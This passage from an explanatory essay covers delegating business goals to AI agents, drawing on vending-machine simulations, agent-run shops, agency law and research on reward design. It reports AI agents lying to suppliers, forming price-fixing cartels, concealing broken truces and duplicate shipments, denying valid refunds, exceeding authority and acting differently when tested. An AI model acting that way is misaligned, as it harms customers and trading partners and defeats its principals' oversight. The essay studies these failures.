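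Larger real businesses have not yet done much better. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to run a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up real businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, which offers same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503. Many human founders also lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents will do in the long run. They do suggest that incompetence is at present a more common problem in real shops than ruthless pursuit of profit.

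### A simulated year of selling snacks

In simulations, agents have made more money and treated other businesses much worse. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It starts with $500 and an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers sometimes demand refunds. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

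Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported on three new models. The table also includes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, coordinated prices, broke truces |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
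| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest average so far, at $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much. Even the best agent is therefore far from the perfect optimiser described in the theorems.

None of the three newest models colluded with its rivals, but several earlier Claude models did. In Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped other practices of its predecessors, such as lying about having paid refunds. This improvement did not last in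 Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case of an agent that recognised a limit and went past it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It later proposed that competitors divide products among themselves or agree on minimum prices, which is much the same as price fixing. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept this from Kimi K3 for a week.

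Antitrust law already appeared in the model's reasoning. An instruction to obey it would have made clear that the owner wants the law to come before the bank balance, whereas an order to do whatever it takes suggests the opposite.

An input missing from the score better explains how Opus 5 treated customers. A customer's satisfaction counts only if it leads to more sales, while a refund lowers the balance at once. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, or about $1.42 a run, and ignored complaints that deserved a refund. This behavior is a more extreme form of the founder's strict refund policy.

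The lies to suppliers are harder to classify. The instruction didn't mention honesty, but every large language model is trained on a great deal of text about why people should not lie, and developers train models to be honest. So the agent was probably able to consider honesty, but gave it too little weight against the balance or treated the instruction as permission to ignore it.

The models that earned more did not consistently behave worse, which suggests that stronger optimisation is not the main cause of bad conduct. GPT-6 Sol earned the most of the three newest models and did not collude, while Opus 5.5 earned the least and deceived its suppliers. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and performed worse, but its better conduct may not be why. At its highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it condensed its memory of the business more than twice as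 often. The averages come from only five or six runs, and Andon Labs puts a margin of $2,094 either way on the figure for Opus 5. Comparisons between models this close in earnings are weak evidence of how capability affects conduct.

### Performance targets and people who would rather not ask

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work than Vending-Bench, which covers a single business. In each of its 40 scenarios, the agent has a multi-step task and a performance indicator to meet, and it can score better by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Every scenario has two versions. In one, the agent is told directly to achieve the result. In the other, the only pressure comes from the indicator. This lets the researchers separate obedience from misconduct that the agent comes up with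 itself.

The researchers tested twelve models and found violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the models between 30% and 50%. When asked separately to judge such actions, the models often recognised that what they had done as agents was unethical. Those cases are better explained by the model overriding a limit than by its lacking information about one. Because the rates vary so much between models, a firm's choice of model may affect conduct more than its wording of the target. But every scenario was built around a conflict between a performance indicator and a rule, so the rates do not show how often an agent would misbehave in a firm's ordinary work.

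All these experiments take the goal as given. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who set it. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing its training data, or setting a goal on a scale between accuracy and profit. Only about 12% to 16% of those who set a goal were honest.

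A person who sets an agent's goal can benefit from a lie without stating one, so they may leave an input out on purpose. The other trials cannot reveal this explanation. Kerr suspected something similar of organisations that reward the wrong behaviour. The founder might be ashamed to write "refuse valid claims if the customer seems unlikely to complain", but she could type "increase profit" and avoid looking at how the agent did it. Asking her more questions about her values would not solve this, since she would have a reason not to answer them fully.

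Köbis and colleagues also had people and language models carry out written instructions. The models were far more likely than the people to comply with a request for complete dishonesty. Specific prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A firm that replaces clerks with AI may therefore lose the safeguard that some clerks would refuse to act dishonestly. However, the die task is much simpler than running a business, and the models in the study are older than those in the latest vending tests.

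### Whether simulations invite bad conduct

Lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody. A model that recognises a simulation may treat it as a game, and people accept bluffing in many games. The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 also try to exploit their customers. An order to do whatever it takes sounds more like the rules of a contest than an instruction from a responsible owner.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think this makes the results harmless. According to TechFeed, he thinks nobody has established whether AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business the way people can tell a video game from real life. Project Vend gives this view some support. In the spring of 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If an agent can mistakenly claim to have a body, it can presumably also be wrong about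 whether its suppliers are real. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, which weakens Petersson's point for them but also makes them more likely to behave differently when they notice a test.

Opus 5 did better in other tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, days before Andon Labs published its findings. The two results are compatible, because a model can have a low average rate of deception across the many situations in an audit and still deceive people fairly often in the few where it has a strong financial target.

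Agents dealing with real customers have also respected limits that weren't in their goals. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, even though it ran its shop poorly. Staff at Fortune (2026) tried to make another Andon Labs agent misbehave while it was buying supplies for a conference, and it refused to get them firearms or marijuana. Unless its instructions covered these requests, its concern about them came from training. The founder can probably leave many such limits unstated, because nearly every shop owner would agree on them. The conference agent also refused to buy edible insects, which a shop might reasonably want to sell, so the concerns an agent learns in training will not always match the owner's.

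Agents cheated in simulations and behaved better in Project Vend's real shops, but the setting may not be the reason. The Project Vend agents ran on older models than the latest simulated ones, had a milder instruction and served customers who mostly wanted discounts. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. A better test would give one model the same simulated business twice, first with the order to do whatever it takes and then with an instruction to earn what an honest shop could. If the model lied only in the first run, the wording prompted the lies. If it lied in both, the founder could not rely on careful wording and would have to restrict what her agent may tell suppliers or check its messages before they go out.

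## Ways to delegate without a complete objective

Firms have always delegated to people without spelling out every objective. A shop owner hires a manager, sets a few limits, relies on his common sense, and corrects his mistakes. The founder can delegate to her AI agent in much the same way, but parts of this arrangement work only because the manager is human.

### Authority within limits

In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon asked why firms employ people when they could buy each service under its own contract. In his model, a worker takes a wage and agrees to do whatever the employer asks within an accepted range, so the employer can wait to see what she needs. Suppose there is an equal chance that tomorrow packing will be worth $200 to the kitchenware shop and answering the telephone $80, or the reverse. If the founder signs a contract for packing today, she gets $140 on average. If she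 hires a clerk who will do either, she can decide in the morning and get $200. Even if the clerk wants an extra $10 a day for being flexible, the founder is $50 better off on average.

The clerk agrees for little extra pay because the range of tasks is limited. He would want far more if it included night shifts. An AI agent doesn't need extra pay to accept a wider range, so the limits on its authority have to protect the founder and other people instead. Simon's employer makes each choice herself, after she has seen the morning's orders. The founder delegates that choice too, so she gains from the flexibility only if the agent chooses roughly as she would.

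Contracts with people leave gaps as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten. Residual control is economists' term for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in the 1980s that this right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect joint profit. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its profits.

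An AI agent can't buy the shop, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network could do something similar by rewarding its photo-tagging system partly for the size of the network, advertising revenue, recruitment and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably hurt all four. This is close to giving the agent long-run profit as its goal and leaves out the same things.

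The founder should therefore keep residual control, though it may be worth less than it seems. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. The founder has formal authority over every price in the shop. But the agent changes prices hourly and has the information behind each change, so she will mostly overrule it on the few prices that somebody complains about.

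### Why a human mover walks around the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another example from AI safety research. A designer rewards a robot for moving boxes across a room with no obstacles. Later a vase of water stands in the robot's path. The reward includes no penalty for knocking over a vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid by the box would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she expects to have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Law and custom add the missing term to her contract, and both sides rely on this when they sign.

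Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that aligned AI will need a similar ability, and that programming in a list of norms won't provide it, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. The mover should probably break the vase if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred. An agent therefore has to predict which actions the community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. People do the latter partly through guilt and shame.

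This argument dates from 2019. Today's language models are much better at predicting condemnation, because they have trained on an enormous amount of text in which people criticise one another. It is less certain that they give the condemnation they predict enough weight. In the vending simulations, Claude Opus 5 noted that price fixing could break antitrust law and later proposed a very similar arrangement to its competitors.

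The predictions have gaps too. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the theory of incomplete contracts to language models in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* and point out that existing models mostly reflect Western values. A model might suggest an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is prohibited. Norms also change after training, so a model trained mainly on text from before COVID-19 could still treat remote work as unprofessional. The founder sells pans in her own country, so foreign customs matter less to her than they would to a multinational, but her agent may still have an outdated idea of what her customers consider fair.

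### What the law expects when instructions are silent

American law has detailed rules for human agents in this position. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises them in its Restatement, which courts often follow. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains that an agent may do what the principal asked and anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For instance, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense but may not sell a house. The agent should interpret the principal's words as she meant them if he knows what she meant, and otherwise as a reasonable person in his position would.

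*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant whose boss tells him at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by a $150 service instead of one that costs $100 or $75. He probably has the authority to do so, because his boss stressed the urgency and set no budget. In a real case, however, a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. According to Open Casebook, the court held that he had no authority to sign it.

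These rules can cover inputs the principal has never thought about. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should reasonably lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the founder had told a human manager to reprice any product at any hour. When the town had to boil its water, the manager should have realised that this instruction no longer allowed him to double the price of kettles there, even though they had never discussed emergencies. Agents must also pass on information they gain at work, so a human buyer who learned that the cheap courier comes at three in the morning should have mentioned it.

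The law is less helpful when reasonable people disagree or have no view. It would be hard to say, for example, what a reasonable person in the agent's position should have concluded about the condolence cards. Even when the answer is clear, the law mostly works by deciding afterwards who pays. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and who may have to pay the extra $50 himself. The threat of liability can't deter a software agent, because it has no money and can't go to prison.

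Desai and Riedl therefore recommend that developers treat agency law as a description of what they should build rather than as a set of rules for software to obey. They think developers have neglected the duty of loyalty in particular. A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, so the principal has less need to list everything the agent should and shouldn't do. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction, and the user may never find out about the cheaper offer. The usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't clearly rule this out. The founder should ask the company that supplies her agent whether it receives payments from any wholesalers.

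### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent could also be unsure what its principal wants and treat her instruction as a clue. Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2017, which they called inverse reward design. The agent starts with a set of possible true goals. It assumes that the designer chose her stated goal because it would lead to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

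P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

and the first term on the right is high if the stated goal would have served that true goal well in those situations. The agent then chooses an action that does reasonably well under all the true goals that remain plausible.

When the founder typed "increase profit", she imagined couriers who come in the afternoon. In that setting, the instruction works equally well whether she values each household's sleep at $0 or at $100 a week. An agent that uses inverse reward design therefore can't infer from it which value is right, and keeps the probabilities it had before. If it thinks the two values equally likely, the night courier's expected value is 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 500 = −$100 a week, so it stays with the day courier.

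In the original experiments, the designer of a simulated robot had set rewards for several kinds of terrain but had not thought of lava. The robot first encountered lava after deployment and avoided it. This is good evidence that the method works when the agent can detect a new feature and counts it among the things that might matter. The method can't treat something as possibly harmful if the agent doesn't represent it at all. It can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that always plans for the worst of its possible goals may turn down every new supplier, since each differs in some way from the old ones and any difference might be bad.

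In an assistance game, the agent learns the person's objectives as it acts. Both aim to maximise the person's utility, but only she knows what it is, so the agent has a reason to watch what she does and to let her stop it. Suppose the agent now thinks there is an 80% chance that the founder doesn't care about the neighbours' sleep and a 20% chance that she values it at $100 per household. Hiring the night courier would gain her $300 a week in the first case and lose her $500 in the second. If the agent hires the courier without consulting her, the expected gain is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 500 = $140 a week. If it proposes the change and she approves only in the first case, the expected gain is 0.8 × 300 = $240. Consulting her is worth $100 a week, even though the agent was already 80% sure she didn't care.

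This assumes that she knows what she wants and answers accordingly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, in either direction, the expected gain from consulting her falls to 240 − 340e. Once she is wrong more than about 29% of the time, the agent does better by acting on its own beliefs. She may well be wrong that often about a dormant input when she first hears of it. An agent that has become certain also gains nothing from her approval, whether or not its certainty is justified. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see promise in building uncertainty into an agent's goal, but note that the results so far are mainly theoretical.

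### Revising the goal and limiting change

The founder might instead give the agent a simple goal for a short time, look at the results, and then give it another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that small steps are safe if the agent wastes nothing and its objective contains the inputs that currently yield the most for the resources spent on them. They also proved that the principal can repeat such steps, choosing the inputs again each time, if the agent moves slowly enough.

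The kitchenware shop started with margin, sales, goodwill and supplier reliability at (1, 1, 7, 7), and their squares could add up to at most 100. Suppose the founder tells the agent to raise margin and sales, and it does so entirely at the expense of goodwill. It can improve things until the shop reaches about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7). At that point, a small increase in margin, sales or goodwill is equally valuable, and an objective that can include only two of them no longer guarantees any improvement. If the founder's utility is the sum of the four inputs, it has risen from 16 to 19.4, out of a maximum of 20.

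She can reach the maximum if the agent can also hold everything outside its objective constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the principal should then pair the most valuable input with the least valuable one. In the first round, she asks the agent to maximise margin plus goodwill while keeping sales and reliability fixed. The squares of margin and goodwill can add up to at most 50, so the agent moves both to 5, which puts the shop at (5, 1, 5, 7). In the second round, she asks for sales plus reliability, and the shop reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) without her ever giving the agent more than two inputs at once.

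However, she had to know all four, which rules out dormant inputs, and see the state of each between rounds. The agent must also not change the shop faster than she can react, which is hard to ensure when it can reprice two thousand products in an hour. Monthly reviews are probably too slow for a goal that the agent pursues hourly, though she could compensate by limiting how far any price may move in a week.

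Holding the unlisted inputs constant is harder still. Some researchers have proposed penalising an agent for how much the world differs from what it would have been without the agent. This penalty could apply to the night courier even if nobody has listed the neighbours, because lorries now arrive at an unusual hour. But it also applies to good changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this objection using the example of the vase, which the mover sometimes ought to break. Similarly, if the shop's old packing material injures people, the penalty would discourage the large, quick change that the founder wants.

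### Adding preferences after training

A firm that builds its own prediction system can train it to predict as accurately as possible and apply the firm's preferences later, when deciding what to do with the predictions. Or it can train the system from the start to avoid the errors the firm most dislikes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out when it is better to apply preferences after training.

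Suppose the shop has a system that estimates the probability that a refund claim is fraudulent. Refusing an honest customer costs the founder $90, and paying a fraudulent claim costs her $30. If the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims rated at 70% really are fraudulent, she should refuse a claim when its probability is at least

90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75

If she later decides that refusing an honest customer costs $270, she raises the threshold to 0.9 and leaves the system as it is.

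The developer could have built her preference into the training by making each error on an honest claim count three times as much. This would lead to the same decisions if the system learned the same things either way, but changing the training changes what it learns. Developers usually add controls that keep a system simple, and these pull its estimates towards the middle. Combined with weighted errors, they can make the system stop distinguishing between cases the firm would want to treat differently.

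Suppose half the doubtful claims have a 70% chance of being fraudulent and half have a 95% chance. The founder should pay the first group and refuse the second, at an average cost of $12.75 a claim. If the system instead gives every claim an 82.5% chance, she refuses them all, at an average cost of $15.75. Changing the threshold can't separate the two groups, because all the claims now have the same probability.

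Gans proves that, under one condition, waiting until after training to apply the firm's preferences is at least as good as building them in, whatever decision the firm faces. The condition is that building them in makes extra information less valuable to the system during training. For a standard way of weighting errors, this holds only if neither weight is greater than 1, and many developers set one higher. Waiting can also be worse when people find it hard to apply the right rule. If the head of customer service sees "78% likely to be fraudulent" and decides by instinct, she may do worse than a system with the threshold built in.

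The founder has less choice with a language model, because its developer has already trained preferences into it. Gans finds that training on human feedback raises welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but makes a model less flexible when different users want different things. For prediction tasks, his argument is a good reason for a firm to keep its preferences in a short, separate rule. The rule doesn't help the founder discover an omitted input, but it makes the input easy to add later if the system predicts something relevant to it. For example, a firm can use a fraud detector's predictions to account for a new concern for honest customers, but not for the neighbours.

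### Principles that tell a model to fill the gaps

Developers of language models now write guidelines that ask for something like the law's reasonable interpretation. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that people would not think to mention. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want it rewritten in another language. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction and the implicit goals people are likely to have.

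This is the easiest remedy for the founder because she doesn't have to do anything, but it works less well for unusual preferences such as her dislike of restocking fees. A written principle also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes, as the lies to suppliers in the vending simulations showed. The founder can strengthen the developer's principles by repeating the important ones in her own instruction, and she should avoid phrases that seem to cancel them, such as "do whatever it takes".

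Stańczak and colleagues suggest that an incomplete objective can also be an opportunity, because it lets more people help decide what a model should do. At the shop, the staff who answer the telephone could write the guidance on upset customers, since they know more about the subject than the founder or Anthropic does.

### When the agent should ask

An agent that is unsure about an unmentioned concern can simply ask, but questions take time. Suppose that an action gains 10 if the founder has no objection and loses 200 if a concern she hasn't mentioned applies. Asking costs 2, and she always answers correctly. Let p be the probability that the concern applies. If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is

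10(1 − p) − 200p

If it asks, it acts only when she has no objection, and the expected result is

10(1 − p) − 2

The agent should therefore ask rather than act when 200p is greater than 2, which means when p is above 1%.

| Chance that the concern applies | Act without asking | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 7.95 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.90 | 7.90 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.50 | 7.50 | 0 |
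| 50% | −95 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | −179 | −1 | 0 |

If the chance that she would disapprove is above 80%, the agent should drop the idea without asking her. If it is between 1% and 80%, the agent should ask, so even an agent that is 98% sure of her approval should check. Anthropic's constitution gives similar advice without numbers. It says that waiting for an answer can take a lot of time on a long task, and that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

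The rule fails if the agent has the wrong probability. Suppose the true chance is 3% but the agent believes it is 0.5%. It acts, for an expected value of 3.7, when asking would have given 7.7. An agent that gives the concern zero probability never asks, however large the possible loss, because it calculates an expected loss of zero, which is less than any cost of asking. An agent that is unaware of the concern behaves the same way.

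A partial solution is for the agent to assign some probability to objections it can't name. If it assumes a 2% chance that something is wrong with any action unlike those it has taken before, it will ask about every such action that could lose more than 100. It can tell the founder that the new courier costs $300 less and comes at three in the morning instead of five in the afternoon, and she can then consider the effect on the neighbours.

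How the agent asks therefore matters a great deal. If it mentions only the saving, she will probably say yes. If she notices an existing concern only half the time, each question prevents half as much harm on average, so asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a concern is above 2%. She will also notice fewer concerns if the agent sends her two hundred questions a day.

She can answer fewer questions if they are about policies instead of single cases. Suppose the agent wants to raise the prices of two thousand products during a local emergency, with the same gain and loss on each, and she would object either to all of the increases or to none. A single question still costs 2 but could prevent a loss of 400,000, so asking it is worthwhile even if the chance that she objects is only 0.0005%.

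Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask might be a sign of its alignment. An agent loses little when the founder overrules it if it wants what she wants, and more if it has other aims. They point out that just counting questions would not work, because a strategic agent could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with her. The founder would learn more by looking at the decisions it made without asking.

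### Whether an AI can supply the missing checklist

When people write down their objectives, they leave out many that they would recognise on a ready-made list, so the founder's agent might help by writing the list. A language model has been trained on text about thousands of businesses, so before it starts work it could ask the founder whether she minds night deliveries, price rises in emergencies or messages signed with her name. It could also adapt the list to her shop and follow up on her answers, as Keeney did with the Seagate executives.

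Recent tests of how well models ask questions have had mixed results. In 2025 Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published QuestBench, a set of problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model has to choose the question that would supply that fact. Leading models did very well on simple mathematics problems but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems, including some they could solve when given the missing fact. Also in 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave AI agents programming tasks with incomplete instructions. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but they solved more of the tasks when they asked questions. Newer models probably do better on both tests.

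In both studies, the model needed the missing information to complete the task. The founder's agent, however, can hire the night courier, save $300 a week and meet its target without learning about the neighbours, so nothing in the task prompts it to ask about them. A model could do perfectly on such tests and still fail to ask about the things that matter most to the founder.

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang is closer to the founder's problem because the model had to learn what a particular person wanted, but the model worked from people's choices and did not interview them. A better test would have one group of managers write their own objectives, give a second group a fixed checklist, and have an AI interview a third. After several months, the researchers would count how many of the agent's decisions each group regretted. Asking managers whether they liked the interview would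 not be enough, because people often don't notice when a different form of help would have served them better.

An AI-written checklist also has two weaknesses that a better model may not remove. A model will tend to propose concerns that people have already written about, so it would be more likely to mention emergency pricing than a trick nobody has tried yet. Like any checklist, it could influence the founder's answers. For example, a supplier that profits from more automated messages would have a reason to suggest that she approve of the condolence cards. She should write her own list first, as Bond and colleagues recommend, and use the model's questions to extend it.

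### Rough limits and mistakes that last

A business owner might find most of this excessive, because firms seldom write down a manager's full objectives. They give the manager a budget, look at the results and correct what they don't like. Tirole's work on the effort of thinking ahead supports this practice. So does Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's description of contracts that people deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to know more later.

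This view is right for many decisions. The founder estimates that the strict refund policy costs her $2,000 a month. If she reads a sample of refusals every week, she will lose about $460 before she changes it, which is equivalent to four to five hours of her time at $100 an hour. She could easily spend longer than that trying to anticipate every kind of claim. She will often learn more about what she wants by letting the agent try something than from an interview.

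Trial and error works only when mistakes can be undone. Suppose the agent ends the agreement with an old supplier, who then promises his whole output to a rival. If there is a 10% chance that ending the agreement is a mistake, and the mistake would cost the founder $40,000, the expected loss is $4,000. Asking her first would take ten minutes of her time, which is worth much less than that. She could let the agent act freely whenever it can reverse the result within a week for less than, say, $500, and require her approval for everything else.

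But it can be hard to tell what is reversible. If the agent doubles the price of a kettle while people's water is unsafe, it can restore the old price in a second, but the people who paid double may remember it for years. An agent that looks only at its own settings would class the price rise as reversible. It needs to consider whether the people affected would be back where they started, which again requires some idea of what they care about. Trial and error also corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. If a supplier quietly offers the shop worse terms because the agent lied to him, the weekly sample of refunds won't show it.

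A limit on authority works only if the agent keeps to it, and Claudius exceeded its authority when it offered an employee a job. The founder can take away an agent's access, but that threat may not affect a model the way fear of dismissal affects a human manager.

She can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's cooperation. Desai and Riedl emphasise that AI agents act on other companies' systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed sets of requests that a program will accept from outside. If the shop's payment system rejects any order above $5,000, the agent can't place a larger one, however it interprets its instructions. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on human agents.

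Limits on what an agent may do work best against single, clearly defined actions. An agent with a $5,000 limit can still place two orders for $3,000 each, and one that can't cancel a supply agreement can pay the supplier late until he leaves. The founder can close these gaps by capping the weekly total and fixing the payment dates, but only if she anticipates the problems. For powers that could do lasting damage, it is safer for her to start with a short list of permitted actions, and add to it as she sees how the agent behaves, than to grant broad access and list exceptions.
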